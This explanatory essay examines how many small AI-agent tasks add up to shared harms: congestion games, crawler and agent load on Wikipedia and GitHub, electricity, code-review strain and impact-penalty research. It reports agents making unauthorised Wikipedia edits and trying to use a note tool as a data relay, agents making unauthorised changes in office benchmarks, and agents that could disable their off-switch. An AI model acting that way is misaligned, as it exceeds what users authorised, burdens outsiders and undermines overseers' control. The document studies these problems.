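
The agents do badly because they choose alike. If each had tossed a coin, the expected average travel time would have been 60.8 minutes, shorter than under any of the four broadcasts. Like household assistants whose forecasts all err in the same direction, copies of one model lose the benefit of independent choices. Giving the agents different information restored some of that benefit. In groups of 20, where agents who weren't warned saw yesterday's travel times, the average was 71 minutes when no agent was warned, 65 when five were, and 95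 when all twenty were.

Other models reacted similarly but less strongly. The warning added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither settled into a permanent jam. Allowing GPT-5.4 mini to reason reduced its average under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, did worse when it reasoned. At its default reasoning setting, the tip alone jammed one road, and the average was 92.4 minutes. Results therefore did not improve steadily with newer models or more reasoning.

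People did much better at the same game. Ezaki and colleagues paid 240 participants, in twelve groups of 20, partly according to how fast they travelled. Whether they saw travel times or the tip with its warning, the groups averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if they had chosen by coin toss. Some participants habitually followed the broadcast and others habitually did the opposite, which may be why the roads stayed balanced.

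The researchers also mixed people with GPT agents in 24 more groups of 20, all of which received the tip and warning. In groups with five agents, people and agents both averaged about 61 minutes. In groups with fifteen, the agents kept crowding one road and the five people learned to take the other, so the people averaged 43.5 minutes and the agents 80.2. The overall average was 71 minutes, well below the 96 of an all-agent group, but nearly all of the remaining delay fell on the agents. If real assistants behaved like this, the delay would fall mainly on the people who had delegated the choice. Those users and the assistants' developers would then have a reason to fix the problem, which they lack when strangers bear the harm.

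### From games to deployed systems

Every game here focuses the agent's attention on the shared resource. The fishing agent has little to do except decide how much to fish, and its instructions explain how the fish recover. A deployed agent that books a flight or writes a program has other work to do and may never learn how much load it puts on a shared resource. This could make overuse worse than in the games, since an agent can't try to conserve a resource it doesn't know about. It could also make overuse rarer, because the agent has no reason to take a share before others do.

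The games also leave out the people who run real infrastructure. The owner of an overloaded server can add capacity, limit requests or block a customer, but the four households had nobody who could do this. Even modest institutions might change the results. In Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues' *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups of agents that elected a leader preserved their resource best.

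The numbers from these experiments don't transfer to deployed agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe their reserve as an abstraction that would need much more physical detail to represent real storage, and its renewal formula is only one of many possible. The groups had between four and fifty members, and the AI agents in each were nearly always copies of one model with the same role. Real users choose among several models and give them different jobs, which should make the agents' choices less alike, though nobody has tested how much variety is enough. Results also varied widely with small changes in setup. A single sentence in a broadcast changed the average travel time by half an hour, and a different reasoning setting changed it by roughly 20 minutes, so an average across these experiments would be a poor estimate of how often deployed agents overuse a shared resource.

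There is little evidence from actual deployments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents interact, warns that agents pursuing separate goals may use up a shared resource, such as prepaid credit for calls to an online service. It cites the GovSim simulation as support. To learn how common the problem is, researchers would need records from real services showing how much load each agent caused and whether it cut back when the service slowed.

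## Which side effects of AI use are already large in total?

Operators of services have published a lot about the load from automated visitors, but they rarely break it down by agent. Some of the totals are very large. To match the million-task example, though, the harm must also come from many separate users who each do a little, and it must fall almost entirely on other people, while nobody charges for it. A company that pays for its own AI use already has a reason to cut back. When the harm comes from a few companies' investment decisions, a regulator can examine each decision, but it couldn't realistically do that for a million small tasks.

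### Crawlers on public websites

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, gives away articles and images but pays for the servers. In April 2025, The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, printed the Foundation's report that the bandwidth used for downloading images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the increase came from crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, which were gathering images for AI models.

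A crawler's visit also tends to cost more than a person's. The Wikimedia Foundation has two main data centres and five others that keep copies of pages close to readers. People often want the same pages at the same time, so one stored copy serves many of them. Crawlers read everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, and those have to come from the main data centres, which is more expensive. According to Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*, bots account for 65% of this expensive traffic.

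On most days the extra load from crawlers costs money but doesn't slow readers down much. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a video of his debate with Ronald Reagan that pages loaded slowly for some users. The Foundation says its systems should have coped with that many viewers. Crawlers had taken up some of the spare capacity, so they did the most harm when readers needed it, as one would expect if damage rises with total load.

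Smaller hosts report heavier loads for their size. *AI-crawlers belasten Linux-infrastructuur*, an article from the Dutch computer users' club HCC, summarises figures from Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the servers for the Linux source code. One site, git.kernel.org, receives about 6 million requests a day for pages that each show a single change to the code. Ryabitsev estimates that legitimate users send only about 2% of the traffic. Crawlers keep 14 to 16 of the site's roughly 90 processor cores busy around the clock.

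Fifteen cores supply about 1.3 million seconds of computing a day, or about a fifth of a second for each of the 6 million requests. If the site's filter, which stops about 66% of requests, rejects them before they use much computing, the figure is closer to two-thirds of a second for each request that gets through. Nobody would object to one such request, but together they take up about a sixth of the system. Most of this load is avoidable, because anyone can download the complete history of the code once and search it on their own machine. The engineers Clagg quoted had a similar complaint about flight searches.

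At other sites, the load from bots would be even larger if operators didn't constantly block them. OSnews' *“AI” tools shit where they eat* quotes the operator of Weird Gloop, which hosts wikis for video games such as Minecraft, as saying that bots would use about ten times as much computing as everything else combined if the company stopped fighting them. Everything else includes tens of millions of human page views a day. Bots also strain university library catalogues, where a search takes more work than fetching a page. HeadTopics' *University libraries warn AI data-scraping bots are overwhelming services* (2026) reports that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill counted 11,329 searches for Finnish music on one day in 2025.

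Donors, universities and taxpayers pay for most of this. Museums Association's *Sector warned of ‘acute threat’ posed by AI scraping bots* (2026) describes University of Edinburgh research with 115 people and organisations in cultural heritage, some of whom compared the strain from the bots to a cyberattack. The consultation is better evidence that the problem is widespread than of its total cost.

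Some crawling does have a price. The Wikimedia Foundation sells companies bulk access to its data, and it allows more requests from operators who identify themselves well. Its *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Foundation was blocking or slowing about a quarter of all automated requests, up to billions a day, because the crawlers broke its rules. Companies that disguise their crawlers pay nothing unless the Foundation catches them.

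It is hard to tell how much of the load comes from AI, because many crawlers imitate ordinary browsers and send their requests through people's home internet connections. heise online's *Wikipedia* describes an episode in which a surprising number of new readers seemed to be in Brazil, and a second look found masses of bots designed to pass as people. Ryabitsev can see that a request is probably automated, but has to infer that it serves an AI company.

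*GooglebotからGPTBotへ*, a post by Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, gives figures implying that five crawlers made 88% of the requests from self-identified AI crawlers in May 2025, with OpenAI's at 30%. AI and search crawling together had grown by 18% in a year across an unchanged set of customers. This is much less dramatic than the hosts' accounts, but the count leaves out crawlers that don't identify themselves, and the hosts that complain are presumably the ones that crawlers visit most.

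Crawling to train AI models therefore only partly fits the concern about unpriced side effects adding up across many separate tasks. Outsiders bear the burden, which mostly goes unpriced, but much of it seems to come from a few companies' decisions about how to collect data. Any of those companies could reduce its load on thousands of websites by changing one program, without knowing anything about individual tasks.

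### Agents that look things up

AI agents that visit websites during a job are closer to the flight search. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had traced millions of automated requests to agents run by OpenAI. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the agents had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a public tool for searching a large database of facts. The Foundation thinks these queries may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

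During that outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). But Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reports that OpenAI was still reviewing the activity with the Foundation and had not verified that its agents played any part.

The agents' behavior also went beyond ordinary side effects. Some edited wikis without permission, and others tried unsuccessfully to use a public note-taking tool as a relay for fetching data from other websites. One company operated all of the agents, so it could have monitored their combined load, which separate users cannot do. Still, the episode shows how costs can reach outsiders even when each query is harmless. The Foundation had to pay for servers and then for the staff time needed to work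 out whose agents had been using them. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies to at least make their agents easy for website owners to identify.

Automated visitors can also do a lot of good. Internet Archive (2026), a digital library whose own servers are strained by AI scraping, asked New York's governor to veto a bill that would force operators of automated tools to disclose their identity and purpose to news sites. It argued that libraries use bots to save pages before they disappear and journalists use them to investigate powerful companies. People also benefit when a chatbot answers them correctly, but they often don't visit the site that supplied the answer. That site may then lose a reader who might have donated or volunteered. Institutions in the Edinburgh research reported losing human visitors while automated traffic grew.

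Defences also cause harm. Ryabitsev's team has had to switch off or restrict some features of git.kernel.org, and many sites now make people prove that they are human. HeadTopics reports that the University of Victoria will block autonomous AI agents from its information systems. The Edinburgh researchers describe such barriers as "new enclosures" around collections that used to be open. The total load also harms researchers who can no longer search a catalogue, but this harm won't appear in the host's computing bill.

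### Platforms that pay or can charge

Some of the fastest reported growth in agent traffic is on a company's own systems. Barak Yagour, a vice-president of engineering at Meta, told a 2026 conference that agents' queries to Meta's systems had multiplied by 30 in six months, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. At that rate, queries double about every five weeks. He also said that an organisation of 1,000 people can produce the load of 100,000 users almost overnight, because each engineer starts ten agents and each agent starts more.

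When Meta's own staff start the agents on Meta's servers, however, the company bears the cost. An engineer may still ignore the load on colleagues, but Meta can give every team a computing budget. Growth of this kind is therefore mostly a management problem for Meta, though it could ruin a small charity.

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, is somewhere in between. In April 2026, GitHub said it had started expanding its capacity tenfold the previous October, and had realised by February that it needed to plan for thirtyfold. It named coding agents as the main reason. Its users were then saving up to 1.4 billion sets of changes, called commits, a month. The Indian Express' *GitHub traces 7-hour outage to critical infrastructure failure* reports that the figure was 2.9 billion by August. On 17 August, part of a data centre failed to cope with a new peak in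 traffic, and GitHub took seven hours and 47 minutes to restore everything.

ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements* gives several causes for the outage besides coding agents. GitHub had misconfigured its automatic scaling system, so it monitored the wrong limit. Scrapers were attacking part of the site. Programs that received no response kept retrying, which raised requests to one login service from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Growth in demand had pushed the system to its limit, and the retries then multiplied the load about tenfold without anyone starting ten times as many tasks.

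Testing one agent on a quiet day would have revealed none of this. But GitHub's capacity isn't fixed, unlike the resource in the million-task example. GitHub can charge its customers, limit their requests or buy more machines, and it says it has added more than 3 million processor cores. Whether the heaviest users pay for the extra capacity depends on GitHub's prices. Programmers still lost hours of work in August because of other people's activity.

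### Electricity, carbon and water

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites estimates of 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours of electricity for one query to a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The higher figure would run a 10-watt light bulb for about two minutes. OpenAI processes around 2.5 billion queries a day, which at the higher figure would use 850,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. At average US emissions per kWh, this produces about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day.

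Over a year, that comes to about 0.3 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 0.3 billion kWh. Bornstein and Bedi report an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection that the world's data centres will use nearly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, more than double their current use. On these figures, queries to one of the most popular AI services take less than a thousandth of the electricity that data centres already use.

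The rest powers model training, other companies' AI services and a great deal of computing unrelated to AI. The per-query estimates also describe short exchanges. An agent that works for hours may call a model thousands of times, so counting its work as one query would badly understate its electricity use. Dividing all data-centre electricity by the number of chatbot queries would give an equally misleading figure for the footprint of a task.

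The price AI companies pay for electricity already covers much of its cost. The unpriced part includes harm from emissions that no tax or cap covers, and new power lines or plants whose cost regulators spread over other customers, as Faivre and Cen described. The IEA expects emissions from US data centres to grow by 70% within a decade, reaching 3.3% to 4.5% of national carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel.

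Carbon's harm is close to the proportional damage in the earlier table. AI accounts for a small part of the world's emissions, so one more ton does about the same harm however many AI tasks are running. That makes carbon easier to price than congestion. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to tax data centres' electricity at 5.2 cents per kWh. The tax would add less than 0.002 cents to a query that uses 0.34 watt-hours, and would raise about $16 million a year from OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily queries.

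Such a tax would lead hardly any users to ask fewer questions, but it would give companies that design chips or choose data centres a slightly stronger reason to save electricity. Bornstein and Bedi object that the tax would penalise clean and dirty power equally, which a tax on carbon would avoid. Efficiency gains alone have so far not stopped AI's total emissions from rising, because people use it so much more. Google, for example, cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold while the total kept growing.

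Water use is harder to judge from a total, because the harm depends on how much water each place can spare, and when. The IEA projects that data centres will consume 1,200 billion litres a year by 2030, also more than double the present amount. That is about 150 litres per person worldwide, or roughly one full bath a year. Taking water from a large river in a wet region may harm nobody, but taking the same amount from a town's shrinking reserve may leave somebody without.

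A few companies decide where to build data centres and how to power and cool them. Once a data centre is built, cancelling a query saves a little electricity but none of the concrete used in construction. Over several years, queries do affect how much gets built, because companies build for the demand they expect, much as Kagan's butcher orders more chickens after enough customers have bought them. But a planning office or utility regulator can see the harm by reviewing each proposed site, at a small fraction of the project's cost. The harm may still be large if the regulator does this badly.

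### Dearer phones

A more expensive phone may be the first effect of AI that most people notice. Data centres, phones and computers all need memory chips, so heavy orders from AI companies can make memory scarce and push up its price.

A price rise of this kind is mainly a pecuniary effect, like the more expensive airline seats. Chip makers receive most of the extra money that phone buyers pay, and the chips that would have gone into phones do useful work in data centres instead.

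A company with billions to spend may still outbid someone who needs a first phone to find work. That is a reason to help people who can't afford a phone, but not to count the whole price rise as an external cost of AI.

Some of the rise in memory prices could reflect a social cost. If data centre owners don't pay the full cost of their emissions or grid use, they can afford to bid more for memory, so an unpriced harm in one market raises prices in another. But the orders come from companies planning data centres, not from users who each start one task, so a memory shortage is a poor example of side effects adding up across separate tasks, however many people it affects.

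### Code review and other reading

Finding more people who can judge the quality of work is harder than buying more servers. Software companies usually ask a second programmer to read each proposed change, known as a pull request, before it goes into the product. If AI lets authors write twice as much, reviewers have twice as much to read, and the author's task may include no penalty for the reviewers' time.

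*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at a mid-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

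| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The amount of code that goes in without human review has grown more than the percentages show, because developers now propose about 310 changes for every 100 they used to propose. On that scale, the number of changes that get no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment from a human reviewer also rose, from about 39 to 65, but much more slowly than the total number of changes.

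He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in code quality, which is a concern if overloaded reviewers let bad code through. The share of changes that were reverts, meaning they reversed an earlier change, fell slightly, and bug fixes were not unusually common in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

He and colleagues estimate, however, that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold, so the number of reverts grew even as their share of changes fell. People who depend on the software care about how many things break, as well as how many new features work. Counting reverts also misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The results are evidence against the claim that review collapsed, but they can't show that the lost human attention was worthless.

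The company was also unusually well placed to cope with the extra reviewing. It gave developers unlimited AI tools, had many new code repositories and could automate much of its reviewing. It paid for the developers who wrote the code, their AI tools and the reviewers. Spending on one coding tool alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. When some employees created extra reviewing for others, their managers could see it and respond. Nobody has that oversight in an open-source project that depends on volunteers, since a stranger can submit a change in minutes and never return.

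Evidence from a larger set of projects suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. By the end of the period, 17% of changes had visible traces of AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines had also fallen by about half since early 2024, even on changes with no trace of AI.

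This last finding may be the closest match to a shared resource running low. If reviewers have limited attention, large amounts of AI-written code leave less of it for other people's code. But some of the code without traces of AI probably came from AI too, and automated checks may have left reviewers with less to comment on.

Reviewing an AI-written change doesn't seem to be quicker, either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance, even after allowing for the size of the change.

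A survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlational evidence that using AI to review code eliminates reviewers' trouble with volume, although it should help them read code. The survey doesn't show that AI review fails, because overloaded teams may be quicker to adopt it. Overall, there is strong evidence that AI adds to the code review load, but much weaker evidence that the added load causes harm.

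Courts, public offices and teams that receive security bug reports face the same imbalance between writing and reading, often with fewer ways to reduce it. A software company may let a program approve a minor change, but a court can't leave a valid filing unread, and other people wait while a clerk deals with it. The many writers act independently and don't pay for the reader's time. In these respects, such offices resemble the million-task example more closely than a data centre or a memory factory does.

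The figures from software don't carry over to court filings or public comments, because these usually aren't labelled as AI-written, as the code changes were at the company He and colleagues studied. A recession or a new law may also increase the number of filings. Estimating AI's part would require knowing how many of the documents AI systems wrote, how long staff spent on them and how much longer everyone else waited.

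A full count would also include the benefits. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may use an AI assistant to bring a valid claim, and a genuine bug report can prevent an attack on thousands of people. Reading a good document takes as much time as reading a bad one, sometimes more. A drop in submissions would therefore be a poor measure of success. Since October 2026, the preprint server arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, and a flat limit like this can hold back good work along with bad.

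## What does a per-task impact penalty measure?

An impact penalty would make an AI weigh, during each task, its effects on the rest of the world against the value of finishing the job. This differs from a flat limit on submissions, which is imposed from outside after people have given their AI systems the work. Whether the penalty could restrain a million small tasks depends on what it counts as an effect and how heavily it weighs a very small one.

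Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, set out the general form:

U = u − μR

The AI chooses whatever gives the highest U. The term u scores the task itself, such as filtering spam. R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts against success at the task. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted u to have a ceiling that the AI could easily approach, so that no gain in u could ever make an enormous impact worthwhile.

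Armstrong and Levinstein had very powerful systems in mind. Such a system, given only the goal of making paperclips, might take over the Earth's resources to make more of them. No list of forbidden actions would ever be complete, so they tried to rule out all large changes without saying which ones were bad. An AI with a working penalty would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone.

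The penalty R compares the world with a baseline, which is harder to choose when other AI systems are acting too. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the AI never turned on. They imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so the AI really could stay off. R depends on how different the AI expects the future to be if it turns on rather than staying off.

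### Lost in the noise

Everything an AI does changes the future, if only by moving some air. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an impact penalty to ignore such changes. They also wanted it to ignore cases like an AI making breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a close election, partly because of the meal. One of their solutions is coarse graining, which describes the world by millions or billions of varied measurements and ignores everything else. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly take over the world without changing some of these measurements.

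Let V be one complete set of readings, with each measurement sorted into ranges. Two worlds with the same V count as the same world. The penalty can then be the largest change in the probability of any V:

R = max |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off)|

Some measurements are unsuitable for an impact penalty. The AI uses no electricity when it is off, so including its own consumption would penalise it merely for running. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude that variable but suggest that the whole county's consumption could be used if the AI's share is likely to be "lost in the noise".

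This is sensible for catching one AI that tries to take over the world, but poor for catching many small loads. Suppose a county's daily consumption follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100,000 kWh, and one task uses 1 kWh. For simplicity, suppose we measure only whether consumption is above its usual average. The probability is 50% with the AI off and about 50.0004% with it on, so R is about 0.000004. A million such tasks would add ten standard deviations and make above-average consumption practically certain, but each task's R would still be tiny because the comparison is with a world that lacks only that task.

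Because 0.000004 is not zero, a large enough μ could stop the task. For a task worth 0.8, as in the million-task example, μ would have to exceed 200,000. At that setting, the penalty for changing the probability of any reading by one percentage point would be 2,000, so the AI could do almost nothing useful. The AI also has to estimate both probabilities, and few forecasts of a county's electricity use are accurate to six decimal places. If it rounds both to 50%, R is exactly zero.

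This version of R can't exceed 1 either, because it is a difference between two probabilities. Once above-average consumption is certain, using ten times as much electricity barely changes R. R measures how easily an observer could tell from the readings that the AI had been on, rather than how much harm it did.

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals explicitly measures impact by detectability. If a nineteenth-century Londoner left no trace in any record, they reason, that person probably had little effect on the present. Similarly, an AI has a low impact if an ideal observer, looking at the world perhaps 50 years later, would need a great deal of data to work out whether the AI had ever run. But nineteenth-century Londoners together burned enough coal to blacken the city, even though most of them left few traces as individuals.

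Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if no single one does, and they suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence or outputs. This might stop several AIs from deliberately combining their efforts. It doesn't help with electricity, because even if each AI ignores the others, the kilowatt-hour its task uses is still too small to distinguish from normal variation in consumption.

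### Vases and lost options

Later researchers wanted penalties that a program could calculate, at least in a small simulated world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) bases its penalty on which situations an agent can still bring about after it acts. In one example, an agent has to cross a room, and the shortest path goes through a vase.

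The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. States that take time to reach can score somewhere in between. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all N possible states:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(reachability after doing nothing − reachability after acting, 0)

The agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β has the same role as μ.

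If the agent can be on either side of the room and the vase can be whole or broken, there are four states. Ignoring travel time, an agent that does nothing can still reach all four. If it walks through the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so d = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If it walks around the vase, d is 0, and even a modest β makes the detour worthwhile. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette is also penalized, but the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty.

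Some earlier methods gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking more vases, but the penalty doesn't grow in proportion to the damage. In a room with a hundred vases that can break independently, breaking one puts half of all possible states out of reach, and breaking two puts three-quarters out of reach. The first vase therefore adds 0.5 to the penalty, the tenth adds only about 0.001, and the total for all hundred is just under 1.

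If an assistant's flight search slows down an airline's website for a second, every state is reachable again a moment later, so d is zero or very close to it. The measure is best at detecting permanent losses, but much of the harm from crowded servers and overworked reviewers is delay.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a list of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the total reward that the agent could expect from that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes:

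Penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

Score = task reward − λ × Penalty / Σ Qᵢ(do nothing)

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, and doing nothing for a step would leave it able to earn 10 on one and 6 on the other. An action that leaves it able to earn 8 and 7 instead has a penalty of 2 + 1 = 3. Dividing the penalty by 10 + 6 = 16 gives 0.1875. At λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, this subtracts about 0.13 from the action's task reward.

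The improvement from 6 to 7 counts against the action so that the penalty also discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that expects to be shut down could pursue almost any goal better if it disabled the switch first. If only losses counted, there would be no penalty for doing so.

All these numbers measure the agent's own prospects, so harm to third parties counts only when it alters the agent's own abilities. Breaking a factory machine lowers the numbers because the agent might have used the machine. But if a travel assistant runs a thousand needless searches and makes other customers wait, it may still be able to pursue every goal on its list as well as before, in which case its penalty is zero. The penalty would work better in the energy game with four households, where draining the reserve also limits what each agent can do later.

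A designer could add an auxiliary goal of keeping other customers' waits short, so that extra load would reduce what the agent could achieve on that goal. But the designer would have to know in advance which harm to look for, and much of the appeal of attainable utility preservation is that it doesn't require this knowledge. One more search would also change the penalty very little, especially after it is divided by the total the agent could achieve on all its auxiliary goals.

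### When small penalties do add up

A penalty inside each task can still work in principle. If R is the unrounded harm to other people in dollars, and μ correctly converts it into the units of the task's reward, then one cent of harm lowers the reward by the equivalent of one cent. A million tasks that each do one cent of harm lose the equivalent of $10,000 in total, and each stops if its harm exceeds its value. For harm that is proportional to quantity, such as the harm from carbon emissions, a developer could estimate the harm per unit once and write it into every specification.

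Congestion is harder, but the right penalty can still do a lot of good. Consider an example with the same damage function as the million-task example, but with task values that range evenly from 0 to 2 instead of all being 0.8. Each task adds one unit of load, and its specification subtracts 1 for that unit, so only tasks worth more than 1 run. A million users have a task to run on a busy day, and 100,000 do on a quiet day.

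| | Tasks that run | Total value | Total damage | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy day, no penalty | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Busy day, penalty of 1 | 500,000 | 750,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Quiet day, no penalty | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Quiet day, penalty of 1 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 2,500 | 72,500 |

On the busy day, the penalty gives the best possible result, even though no task has access to the total while it runs. On the quiet day, the same penalty is worse than no penalty, because most of the 50,000 tasks it stops would have been worth running. The best penalty for that day is about 0.18.

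To choose the right number, whoever writes the specification would need to know how damage rises with load and how many other people have tasks to run. They would also need to know how much those tasks are worth, because that determines how many will go ahead despite the penalty.

### Choosing μ

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the weight on the penalty as partly a unit conversion, since impact and task reward may come in different units. The weight can also be set so that a penalised agent behaves as it would if it maximised its reward under a fixed limit on impact. When many agents share a crowded resource, the limit that matters applies to their total load, so a designer can't find the right weight by watching one agent.

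According to Lindner and colleagues, designers often start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent behaves as they want. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned against relying on this, because a designer might lower the penalty weight μ a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range entirely on the next step.

A designer has more room for error if dangerous plans have a much larger impact than useful ones. Suppose a useful plan has u = 0.5 and R = 1, while a catastrophic plan has u = 1 and R = 10. The useful plan becomes better than doing nothing once μ falls below 0.5, and the catastrophic plan overtakes it only once μ falls below about 0.056. A designer who reduces μ by a tenth at a time will find the useful plan long before the catastrophic one.

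Side effects that add up reverse this order. A single flight search has less impact than almost any other useful action, so a μ high enough to stop it would stop most useful work first. A designer who tests agents one at a time will see each one behave well and have no reason to raise μ again.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) automate the adjustment for language-model agents by raising the weight after harmful outcomes and lowering it after harmless ones. Their method relies on somebody observing the harm after each action, but nobody is likely to record a stranger's split-second delay.

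### Good side effects

A penalty on change can also discourage the wrong changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste the plant releases. If two reactions are equally productive, the AI will prefer one that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a larger mass of harmless waste, such as oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't solve this, because a heavy penalty makes the AI shut down the plant and a light one still allows the toxic waste.

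They also point out that if the AI discovered a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its other work, it should do so, but the penalty would discourage this.

Small benefits add up just as small harms do. If each of a million coding agents could correct an error in public documentation while doing its task, and each correction were worth ten cents to later readers, preventing the corrections would cost $100,000. Some corrections would be wrong, and somebody would have to review them, so a developer might reasonably prefer agents that do only what users ask. But that choice depends on which changes are good, and a penalty based only on the size of a change doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues note that attainable utility preservation can reflect such judgements through its choice of auxiliary goals. The designer then has to specify what is valuable, which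 is the difficulty that impact penalties were supposed to reduce.

### Tests from gridworlds to office work

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, simulated worlds a few squares across. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human or disabling its off-switch. The full method got the best outcome in all five. An earlier form of relative reachability did so in three, and an ordinary learning agent did in two. The agent avoided the human even though its reward had no term for one. In one experiment, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough.

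That is good evidence that an agent can end up protecting other things around it by protecting its own options. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried the method in SafeLife, a set of larger puzzle worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and one change can spread. The method reduced side effects there too. But these tests each involved only one agent, so they couldn't show whether the penalties would contain the combined side effects of many agents.

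More recent tests of language-model agents often check whether the agent's changes were authorised instead of measuring their impact. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and a program searched the agent's log for any others. It found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. For instance, an agent asked to reply to a customer might also comment on a related internal ticket.

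The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two completed similar shares of the tasks. Requiring confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but it also reduced task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. A designer who raises μ faces a similar trade-off between caution and task completion.

The program didn't count actions that only read information, so an agent could run 881,076 fare searches, send the one email its user requested and get a perfect score. Checking permission also can't identify combined harm when every user has authorised their own part of it, as when thousands of people each ask an assistant to file a document with the same court.

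### What developers tell their models

Some developers' general rules for model behaviour also mention people other than the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a rule that assistants should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and favour methods that cause little disruption to users and "non-users" alike. Most of its examples were things a user would notice, such as spending money, sending emails or deleting files. The web requests it listed were ones that change outside documents or contain sensitive data about the user. Ordinary fare searches were not included, though the general rule could cover them.

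The same document required every agreed scope of work to include a time limit, after which the assistant must stop until somebody confirms a new scope. An assistant following this rule could not watch for a €600 fare indefinitely. The limit would restrain each task but not the number of tasks. The guidance on side effects did not address the combined load of many assistants. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer guidance on side effects among the changes.

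Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states the broader aim that its model Claude should help society as well as the people it works for. Such written guidance can cover harms that a formula leaves out, because a model can take a stranger's wasted time into account even when its own abilities are unaffected. But a model following this guidance still has to predict whether its next thousand searches will delay the airline's other customers, which depends on traffic it usually can't observe.

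## What should count as one task's effect when other AI systems are running?

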